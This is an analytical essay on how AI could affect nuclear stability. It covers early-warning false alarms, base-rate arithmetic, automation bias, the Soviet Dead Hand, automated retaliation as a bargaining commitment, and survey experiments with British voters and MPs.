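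China's military already teaches troops to change how their vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025). Chinese units also practise feeding false data into enemy systems and noticing when their own machines are wrong.

The RAND report is about warfare in general, but deception carries an added risk with nuclear forces. A government that simulates the movement of nuclear launchers may convince its rival that an attack is coming, whereas a general who misleads the enemy about the position of his tanks only gains by it. Decoys are safest when they have been in place for years and everyone knows that some exist. A sudden burst of false radio traffic in a crisis protects the missiles but also gives the other side the doubtful evidence that Schelling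 worried about.

### When a false belief is enough

Fear of these capabilities can do harm even if none of them works. In Schelling's model, waiting is the better choice as long as the probability of an enemy attack stays below 1 − *Qh*, where *Q* is the chance of a clean sweep and *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack. Suppose *h* is 0.9, and take the two values of *Q* from the example of the 100 launchers. A government that thinks *Q* is 0.37 can tolerate a probability of attack of up to 0.67 before striking first looks better. If it thinks *Q* is 0.86, the limit falls to 0.23. The government acts on its own estimate of *Q*, so the true value affects its decision only if the estimate is reasonably accurate.

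Horowitz argues that people often overrate new technologies. During such a "hype period", an attacker might overestimate its ability to find submarines, or a defender might overestimate its enemy's ability to do so. Either error could create the pressure to strike first that Horowitz associates with a loss of confidence in second-strike forces. Horowitz also expects nuclear powers that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, and those that doubt them to take more, such as automating parts of a launch.

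Pimpale expects much the same reaction well before a constellation of interceptors is complete. States that think AI may weaken their deterrent would have reason to build more warheads, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as a warning arrives. They might also interfere with one another's satellites or attack the industries that support a rival's AI. A government would have reason to act now even if it thought only that its enemy might be able to disarm it in ten years, because new missile submarines can take about that long to build.

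Uncertainty affects the two sides differently. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine an AI system that gives the American president the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would probably doubt it, which makes an American first strike less likely. But Chinese leaders can't observe the president's doubts. They would see the satellites, the sonar trials and the articles claiming that submarines can no longer hide, and would have to plan for the possibility that the system worked. They would have little reason to believe American officials who said it didn't, because those officials would say the same if it did.

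## AI in early warning and nuclear command

A government that fears losing its missiles in an attack may rely on launch on warning, a posture whose safety depends on the warning being accurate. Warnings pass through nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and give the order. Schelling's spiral of fear starts with operators who must decide whether a doubtful signal is a plane or a seagull. AI may tell the two apart better than operators can, but it may also make everyone more confident than the evidence justifies.

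### From the sensor to the leader

Suppose an American satellite picks up the heat of a rocket engine over Asia, about a minute after ignition. Software has to distinguish the rocket's plume from fires, sunlight on clouds and ordinary space launches. Machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, suits this kind of pattern recognition. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways it could be used, such as comparing the plume with the recorded infrared signatures of earlier launches or spotting odd readings that point to a broken sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

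Ground radars can confirm the launch only after the missile has climbed above their horizon, which takes several more minutes. Officers at a warning centre then compare the satellite and radar reports with intelligence about the rival's forces. AI could do this by data fusion, combining the inputs into a single picture. But interpreting a launch is harder than detecting it. Agahi notes that an AI system may lack the understanding of political and military context needed to decide whether the launch is a real threat.

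If the officers believe the warning, they call the leader into a conference, where advisers present options prepared in advance. A decision-support system could rank those options, estimate casualties or predict the enemy's reply. Any order the leader gives then travels to the forces over networks that AI could monitor for intruders. Communications security is the use of AI least likely to mislead a leader, although software that blocked a genuine order would violate the "always" requirement of the always/never dilemma.

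The leader's order has to be carried out before the incoming missile lands. A land-based missile is in flight for roughly 30 minutes, so if detecting and assessing it takes five minutes, and sending and carrying out the order takes ten, the leader has about 15 minutes to decide. A missile from a nearby submarine could land in less time than the other steps take.

### What militaries use in 2026

There is little public evidence of AI inside the formal nuclear chain of command. In September 2025, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, wrote that he knew of no nuclear state that intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. The same paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), called indirect use "all but certain". Nine months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear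 Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, with some progress in the cybersecurity of nuclear communications.

Most known projects are peripheral to nuclear warning and command. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* describes an Air Force plan for one AI interface to maintenance data now scattered across about 60 systems. The interface would help keep old missiles working but would have no role in launching them. A Defense Innovation Unit project is closer to early warning. Agahi reports that the unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find threats that analysts might miss.

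A more alarming account, Daryl Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), says that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command. The article names no particular system, and Russia and China disclose little that would confirm or refute this. Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for ordering retaliation, but that system did not use machine learning.

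Part of the disagreement is about which systems count as part of nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, according to Shanahan, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* counts intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as part of the problem. On that broader definition, AI is already used in nuclear command, and a leader may depend on it without knowing.

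In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military began planning a response to a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false and AI had helped to produce it, according to sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation. The error could have led to a confrontation between two nuclear powers even though it involved no missile warning system. A rule requiring human approval for nuclear launches would not have caught it.

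### Three false alarms

The best-known warning failures happened without machine learning. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live system. Interceptors took off. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who saw no missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

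On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip began inserting digits where warning messages should have shown zero incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The missile count on the displays kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors detected no missiles. The same chip caused another false alarm three days later.

The Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, depended more on one person. A new satellite system, Oko, falsely reported one American missile and then four more because sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered its sensors. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors, though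 he later said he had never been certain.

In all three cases, the people on duty had a reason, independent of the faulty part, to doubt the alarm. In 1979 and 1980 they could ask the sensor operators directly. Petrov had less to go on, and a different officer might have passed the warning up the chain of command. If AI merges every source into one high-confidence display, officers might no longer see the kind of disagreement between sources that let officers notice the error in these cases.

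### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on average it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098,

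or about 1 per cent. Out of 100 alarms, 99 would be mistakes.

Better detection would hardly change the chance that an alarm is real, which would still be about 1 per cent even if the system caught every attack. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but even if AI made them a hundred times rarer, or one every 2,700 years, the chance would rise only to about 50 per cent.

Adding a separate sensor helps more, as it does in the search for mobile launchers. Suppose that satellites and radars each have the original error rates, their errors are unrelated, and an alarm counts only if both report an attack on the same day. About 99 per cent of alarms are then real. If the same fusion software processes both feeds, and one in every 100 of its false alarms appears in both, the figure falls back to about 50 per cent. Software that makes each sensor more accurate could therefore make the whole system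 less trustworthy if it gives both sensors a common fault.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. In a grave crisis, the daily chance of attack might rise to one in 1,000. An alarm from the original single system would then be real about 91 per cent of the time, although the screen would look the same. But crises also bring exercises, dispersals and jamming, which can confuse sensors. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold too, the figure would drop to 50 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which is a reason to distrust any display that gives a leader a single percentage for the chance that an attack is under way.

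### Learning from attacks that never happened

Because no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, developers would have to train warning software on simulated data too, as Horowitz points out. They have many real exhaust plumes to learn from, recorded over decades of missile tests, space launches and conventional wars, so software that recognises a single missile need not rely wholly on simulation. But there are no recordings of hundreds of nuclear missiles launched at once, or of a rival doing everything it can to blind the sensors first, and there is little data to help software tell an attack from a test that looks like one. The software would therefore face unfamiliar conditions in a crisis, when its output matters most. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using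 AI safely for nuclear decisions.

Simulations also contain their designers' guesses. In 1983, Petrov assumed that a real American attack would be huge. A developer with the same assumption would build a training set full of huge attacks, and the resulting software might dismiss a handful of missiles as a glitch. That would have been correct in 1983, but it would be disastrous if a rival opened a war with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

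Testing can't fully solve the problem either. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives a false alarm on no more than one day in a million, testers would need about three million days (roughly 8,200 years) without one. They can replay old sensor data much faster than real time, but the replays cover only the kinds of events that sensors have already recorded.

Spoofing, or deliberately feeding a system false signals, makes its error rates unreliable. Sunlight can trigger false alarms by chance, but an adversary could wait for a crisis, when leaders would be readiest to believe an alarm, and send matching false signals to several sensors at once. That would defeat the protection that separate sensors normally give.

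A nuclear power has little reason to fake an attack by its own forces, because the target might respond with a real one. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight might have more reason. A nuclear power planning a real attack would prefer to hide it, or to cause so many false alarms beforehand that operators started ignoring them. If false alarms came on one day in 100, only about one alarm in 10,000 in the first example would be real.

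An adversary can mislead nuclear commanders without spoofing their sensors. Shanahan warns of deepfake audio or video in which a leader appears to make a threatening statement during a crisis. The Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) describes slower damage, in which fabricated reports and altered satellite data swamp analysts with plausible leads they have to check. This could delay a true warning even if nobody believed a false one. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, speaks more generally of the need to protect the integrity of information behind operational decisions.

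### When people trust the machine too much

Human oversight is the usual answer to all these problems, but it works only if people are willing to overrule the machine. Automation bias gives some reason to doubt that they will. In the classic experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simplified flight task. The gauges were always right, and half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right.

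When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it noticed the event only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without an aid. When it recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, which is the error Petrov avoided. The students had little training and little at stake, so the percentages don't carry over to a warning centre. The experiment does show that people may follow a mostly reliable machine even when reliable evidence in front of them contradicts it.

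Trained soldiers made similar mistakes under real pressure during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on its radar. The crew had about a minute to decide and no working link to the wider network, which could have corrected the error. They fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

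The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot ran largely automatically and that its crews had trained to trust it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile. With about 60 batteries operating, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to produce an error. The base-rate problem arose again here, along with faulty identification, a broken communications link and too much trust in the system.

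Large surveys suggest that automation bias depends on what people know. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment (one with a plan fixed in advance) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

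People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also made a difference. These results are more hopeful than the students' performance in 1999 because they suggest that knowledge can help. But the respondents were members of the public answering an online survey, and they had no experience of standing watch with only a few minutes to decide.

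*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studied a group closer to the people who would use these systems. It compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. Training is a plausible explanation, though people who choose a military career may differ from the public in other ways. The study also warns that the danger may come from senior officers, who decide how much their units will rely on a system. An operator with no automation bias could still pass on the system's mistake by following those officers' orders.

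### Three stages of trust

Horowitz puts these findings into a three-stage model. In the first stage, hype, people are overconfident in the technology and automation bias is most dangerous. Accidents and disappointment then produce a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. Experience finally brings calibration, when trust roughly matches performance. His example of a trust gap is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though repeating rifles were better and available.

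The model is useful because it covers the danger of too little trust as well as too much. If AI became good at exposing false alarms, officers who ignored it would go without that protection. But Horowitz describes the model as notional, and it would be easy to fit to almost any history. A serious test would require identifying which stage a force is in before an accident happens.

Exercises could do that if the organisers secretly planted errors. Suppose three forces each run 1,000 drills with a system that is right 950 times and wrong 50 times. The results might look like this.

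| Force | Accepts correct outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 940 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 945 of 1,000 |
| In a trust gap | 600 of 950 | 5 of 50 | 645 of 1,000 |
| Calibrated | 930 of 950 | 8 of 50 | 972 of 1,000 |

The column for wrong outputs is the most important, because in nuclear warning one wrong output can matter more than all the correct ones. A commander who looked only at how often operators agreed with the machine might think the overconfident force was doing best. Even that force's final score is close to the calibrated force's, because the machine is seldom wrong.

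Even with such drills, nobody would know how accurate the machine is in a real nuclear attack, so nobody could say exactly how much to trust it. Operators usually know when they are in an exercise, and planted errors will resemble the failures that the organisers thought of. Operators whose trust is well calibrated for tracking test launches might still trust the machine far too much in a war.

It is also unclear whether the stages come in that order. Horowitz and Kahn found slight distrust among the least experienced people and automation bias among those who knew somewhat more, whereas the model begins with overconfidence. Their survey compared different people at one moment, while the model describes a community over time, so the survey doesn't strictly contradict the sequence but can't confirm it either. Frequent software updates complicate the sequence further, because a crew that has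 spent two years learning a system's weaknesses may have to start again when a new version arrives with different ones.

Horowitz also allows that a small trust gap could be useful for detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias. The base-rate example supports this. If 99 in 100 alarms are false, an officer is sensible to start by doubting the machine, even if it is well engineered.

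### More time, or more to read

The best argument for AI in early warning is that it could recognise a launch sooner, giving leaders back some of the time lost to faster missiles. Horowitz uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Time pressure pushes people towards System 1. In the earlier time budget, cutting detection and assessment from five minutes to two would give the leader three more minutes to think.

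AI gives a leader more time to decide only if the military leaves the minutes it saves for that decision. The military might instead use them to prepare a faster launch, or to add new reports and options to the conference. The argument that AI saves time also assumes that it removes more work than it creates.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI can send leaders warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can digest them. Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Lin works on technology and security. They add that even accurate information may mislead without context. In their example, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack. Any early dispersal of launchers invites this misreading.

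*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues that leaders would misjudge nuclear choices even with perfect information. One cause, it says, is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. The evidence comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that the United States could end sooner, with no further American troop deaths, by launching a nuclear strike on a major city.

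Some participants chose between continuing the war and launching a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6 per cent preferred the strike. Among others, who were offered a strike that would kill two million, support was only slightly lower, at 27.6 per cent. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using either rose to 40 per cent because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

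The experiment involved no AI, and its participants were ordinary citizens with no advisers, so it can't show that AI makes numbing worse. It is more informative about option generation. A system that listed several strikes of different sizes might make one seem reasonable merely by placing it beside a worse one, even if every casualty estimate was correct. Kimball raises a related worry in the Arms Control Association article, that commanders under pressure will receive menus of responses from an algorithm and neglect more creative solutions.

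The two arguments mostly concern different decisions. Extra minutes help leaders find out whether an attack is real, because radar data can arrive and officers can telephone a sensor site, as they did in 1979. Extra time helps less with choosing a response, where the problem is how people weigh deaths and compare options. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) warns that decision-support systems can add new biases to those leaders already have. The case for AI is therefore stronger for processing sensor data, where it can remove false tracks and identify broken equipment, than for helping leaders choose a response.

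Even near the sensor, the benefit of AI depends on keeping some sources separate and giving officers the authority to disagree with the software. Horowitz expects militaries to be careful about this, since they want their weapons to work and don't like to give up control of them. His argument is a fair reply to predictions that governments will hand over the decision to AI. It is less reassuring about the gradual spread of AI through intelligence reports, because that can happen without anyone making a decision that looks dangerous.

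The minutes AI saves matter most under launch on warning. A president who is confident that the submarines will survive an attack can wait for radar confirmation, or until the first warheads land, and does not have to launch nuclear weapons on the basis of a computer's judgement.

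## Automated retaliation and the credibility of nuclear threats

The older reason for handing part of a launch decision to a machine is to ensure retaliation even if nobody in the government is alive to order it. Leaders may want this if they doubt that their submarines will survive an attack or expect to die in its first minutes. Another reason is to make threats more credible in bargaining. Few people believe a threat to start a nuclear war if the person making it can still back down at the last moment, and a machine that fires regardless would remove that choice.

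### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which was designed to carry a launch order to the missiles after an American strike had destroyed the normal chain of command. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it.

In a crisis, the General Staff would send a coded message to a radio bunker about 65 kilometres south of Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, and it allowed the bunker to act alone if it lost contact. If detectors registered both nuclear explosions nearby and a break in communications with the General Staff, the equipment would assemble a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to special rockets up to almost 1,000 kilometres away. During a flight of about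 30 minutes, these rockets would pass over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the order by radio, and the missiles below would launch without their crews' help.

American intelligence tracked a Soviet test on 13 November 1984. A communications rocket from Kapustin Yar relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka, showing that at least the relay worked.

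Specialists dispute whether a person in the bunker had to approve the order. Blair thought a small team carried out some mechanical steps and the rest was automatic. The Independent cited other specialists who found his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

Retired Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the Soviet Union adopted a fully automatic trigger for nuclear retaliation. In Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon, General Varfolomei Korobushin says that light, radiation and pressure sensors would trigger the launch without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later the missile designer Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed this trigger but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had halted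 work on such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable (Burr and Savranskaya 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

The best evidence favours Surikov and Danilevich. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode in a dangerous period and telling the enemy they had done so. The idea won too little support, and the system never operated that way. Perimeter was probably an automatic relay with a person somewhere in the chain, though outsiders do not know how much freedom that person had.

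Perimeter could even have made a mistaken war less likely. Podvig explains that Soviet planners preferred to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before retaliating. Leaders who know that their forces will retaliate even if they die have less reason to launch on a satellite warning alone. But Moscow never explained these procedures to Washington, and retaliation can't deter an enemy who doesn't know to expect it.

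The Dead Hand's safeguards were also weakest in a crisis, when communications are most likely to fail and commanders are most inclined to believe the worst. When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger the system, Korobushin answered that it was switched on only in a crisis. A RAND analysis lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

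Russia seems to have kept Perimeter. An Interfax report translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* described the system as modernised, and The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin urged officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command. Neither report says whether the upgrades involve AI.

The United States relied on people to address the same problem. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were almost the same as Perimeter's.

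### Weapons without crews

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo, automates a different part of retaliation. A person could still order the attack, but the torpedo would carry it out without a crew. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that in theory Poseidon could wait near an enemy coast for years. That would make it hard to destroy in a first strike, but an order might also have trouble reaching it. Moscow would have to rely on a signal getting through the water or let the software attack when signals stopped, as a dead hand system would.

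Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States considered the option for its new B-21 and decided against it. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016, "I like the man in the loop." But for a country with only a few nuclear weapons, an uncrewed aircraft or vessel that can stay out for months may look safer than one that has to keep returning to a known base. The drawback is that it has no crew to question a strange order or notice a fault.

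### Giving up the option of backing down

Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, provided the other driver sees it in time. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that an automated launch system could serve the same purpose, because a computer will carry out a threat that a sane leader would abandon.

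Suppose that yielding would cost the target of a threat *V*, that a nuclear attack would cost it *L*, and that it sees a probability *r* of being attacked if it resists. It does better to yield when

*r* × *L* > *V*.

If *L* is 1,000 times *V*, any probability above 0.1 per cent is enough.

Suppose a target will yield to a nuclear threat only if it thinks the probability of attack is above about 0.1 per cent. It thinks there is a 0.05 per cent chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, so it resists. The leader then announces that a computer will fire if the target crosses the line, and the target thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the system exists, is switched on and works. The target's estimate of the probability of attack rises to about 1.05 per cent, roughly ten times the limit. It now does better to yield, even if it is almost sure that the leader is bluffing.

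For the leader making the threat, though, a nuclear war might be 1,000 times as bad as winning the prize would be good. In that case, a machine that can't be stopped is worth the risk only if the target yields more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The leader would do better to announce the machine but secretly keep an off switch. The target can work that out, and an off switch in software is even harder to observe than a steering wheel in a game of chicken. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable by testing the system, staking its reputation in public or sending private warnings.

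Automated retaliation also exposes both sides to the risk of accidental war. If the warning system in the earlier example, which gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, were connected directly to the missiles, it would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake over a 30-day crisis. If each side's loss from war were 1,000 times the value of what they are disputing, the accident risk alone would give each an expected loss of three times that value. A trigger like Perimeter's, which responds only to nuclear explosions, would be much safer than one that reacts to aircraft on radar, but it would be no use for threatening retaliation against anything short of a nuclear attack.

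Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might make the target more willing to back down. That is true only if backing down gets the machine switched off, since otherwise the target faces the same danger whether or not it yields. That danger may instead give the target a reason to attack the machine, because in Schelling's first-strike model waiting is more dangerous when a rival might fire by accident.

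### A survey of British voters and legislators

There are no real cases on which to test the commitment argument, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain, registering their predictions in advance. Participants read that in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

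In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, and in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. The automated version also states that the system is on.

In the first experiment, 800 members of the public each read one version. The wording stated bluntly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left that sentence out because a real system might have an override. The third used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order.

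| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to back down | Strong opposition to crossing the line rises from 10.9% to 20% | Slightly greater, but not statistically significant | Support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
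| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The MPs thought a nuclear attack was about equally likely in both versions, yet they were less willing to fight when a computer was in charge. The simple rule can't explain this, because neither the estimated probability nor the loss had changed much. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine and chosen to be careful, or that they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for not fighting.

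*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, included a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised their estimate to 38.5 per cent, and automation added almost nothing.

The effects are also smaller than the calculation above would suggest. Between 42 and 47 per cent of the public in the first experiment still supported crossing the line. Under the yielding rule, someone who saw a 39 per cent chance of a nuclear attack and still chose to resist would have to think the attack less than 2.6 times as bad as giving in. More likely, people don't make such choices by multiplying the chance of an attack by its harm. They may care about keeping a promise to an ally, or expect that yielding once will invite another demand.

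Unlike leaders in a crisis, the participants had no advisers or secret intelligence, and nobody was going to die because of their answers. Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is ten or eleven people, and most MPs would have no direct part in the decision. The biggest limitation is that the researchers told everyone the system was on, which removed the doubt that a real leader would find hardest to overcome. The experiment is fair evidence that people might respond to an automated threat they believed, but it can't establish that they would believe one.

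### Does the United States need a dead hand?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin first called for an American dead hand in the online magazine War on the Rocks in 2019, and later argued that the need had grown. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the aim as deterring a nuclear attack on the United States, unlike the coercion in their Estonian scenario. The worry is that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond. An attack might destroy the American command system before the president could order retaliation, or panic the president into a bad order. If retaliation were automatic, an enemy could not prevent it by killing the president.

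Schwartz and Horowitz write that nearly all scholars, including those who see benefits in nuclear automation, think that removing people from the decision is very risky. Their examples of failure include nuclear false alarms, such as the one Petrov dismissed, and accidents with civilian software. Automated flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Share prices recovered, but the destruction of a city by a mistaken nuclear launch would be irreversible. A third party might also hack the system to start a war, and an enemy could hack it to prevent the retaliation it is meant to guarantee.

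AI could make these problems worse than they were in the 1980s. Engineers can inspect a fixed rule that requires explosions and a loss of contact before retaliation, but they would find it much harder to predict what a machine-learning system would do in a nuclear war.

Lowther and McGiffin are right that short warning times threaten the president and the command system. But a country with submarines at sea doesn't need to retaliate within minutes, as long as someone with authority survives and can get a message through. More successors, more command aircraft and better radios improve the odds of both. British prime ministers leave a handwritten letter in each missile submarine with instructions in case the government is destroyed. A dead hand makes more sense for a country whose missiles would all be gone within the hour, and the United States is not in that position.

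### Who would automate first?

That difference is central to Horowitz's prediction that states unsure of their second-strike forces will take the most dangerous risks with automation. There is little evidence on this prediction, and some of it counts against it, though the prediction sounds sensible.

Russia looks like the best case of a state automating its nuclear forces because it fears losing the ability to retaliate. It has Perimeter and Poseidon, and it has made no public promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Horowitz, however, links Russian interest in uncrewed weapons to a different worry, that Russia's conventional forces are weaker than America's. The Soviet record is also mixed. Almost all the officials in the Pentagon study believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike, and their fear helps to explain why they built Perimeter, but the leadership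 apparently refused to remove the human from the system.

It is unclear how confident Soviet leaders were in their ability to retaliate. Surikov said that the best-informed among them doubted their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. Podvig cites a Soviet document estimating that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 American targets. A planner could reasonably consider that surviving force either frighteningly small or sufficient.

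North Korea's written policy fits the prediction better. A law it adopted in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. However, the law doesn't mention a machine and may only describe standing orders to officers. Horowitz also names Pakistan as a country that might be tempted to automate, but there is no public evidence that it has automated any launch decision. Either country could get much of the same effect by letting local commanders fire, which is cheaper and requires no new technology. Stronger evidence of automation would be communications rockets like Perimeter's, or exercises in which launch orders go out without an officer confirming them.

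The United States, with its secure submarines, has so far behaved as Horowitz would expect. It chose a crewed bomber, and its 2022 nuclear policy review committed it to keeping a human "in the loop". But it also delegated launch authority for decades after it had missile submarines at sea. A government can trust its weapons to survive and still doubt that an order will reach them, so Horowitz's prediction must also account for a government's confidence in its command system.

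China may provide a better test, because its position is changing. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an estimate that its arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. If Horowitz is right, China should become less interested in risky automation as its forces become harder to destroy. It would count against this prediction if China automated more of its launch process anyway.

In the Estonian scenario, Russia's arsenal is large enough to survive almost any attack, but Putin still automates the nuclear threat to keep NATO out of a war he started. This suggests that a government with that aim might want to automate its threat even if it were completely confident in its second strike.

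## Escalation at machine speed in conventional war

Machines could help start a nuclear crisis even if they have no control over nuclear weapons. Armed forces are automating conventional weapons and war planning much faster than nuclear command systems, and a war between nuclear powers would probably begin with conventional ships, aircraft and missiles.

AI could cause a conventional war to escalate in four ways. Automated systems on opposing sides could react to one another before people can step in. A machine could cause an accident that the other side mistakes for a deliberate attack. Leaders who expect to lose their forces, or their lives, within hours could strike early or hand their authority to subordinates. An attack on a conventional command network could damage a nuclear one that shares its equipment. Writers often use "flash war" loosely for several of these dangers, but only the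 first requires fast machines on both sides. Slowing those machines down would not protect nuclear forces that share a satellite with conventional ones.

### A loop that grows or fades

Suppose two fleets face each other in a disputed strait, and each has automated systems that answer the other's last action with one 1.2 times as strong. If the first fleet acts at strength 1, the second answers at 1.2 and the first replies at 1.44. Each full exchange therefore multiplies the intensity by 1.44, and after ten exchanges it has grown by

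1.44¹⁰ ≈ 38.

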